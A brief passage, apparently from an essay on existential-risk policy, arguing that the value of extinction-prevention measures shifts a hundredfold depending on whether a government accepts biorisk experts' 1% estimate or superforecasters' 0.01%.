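Their objection is much stronger against policies whose main benefit is preventing extinction, particularly if they are expensive or restrict what people may do. A measure that cuts extinction risk by a given percentage might be worth $10 billion to a government that accepts the biorisk experts' 1%, but only $100 million to one that accepts the superforecasters' 0.01%.
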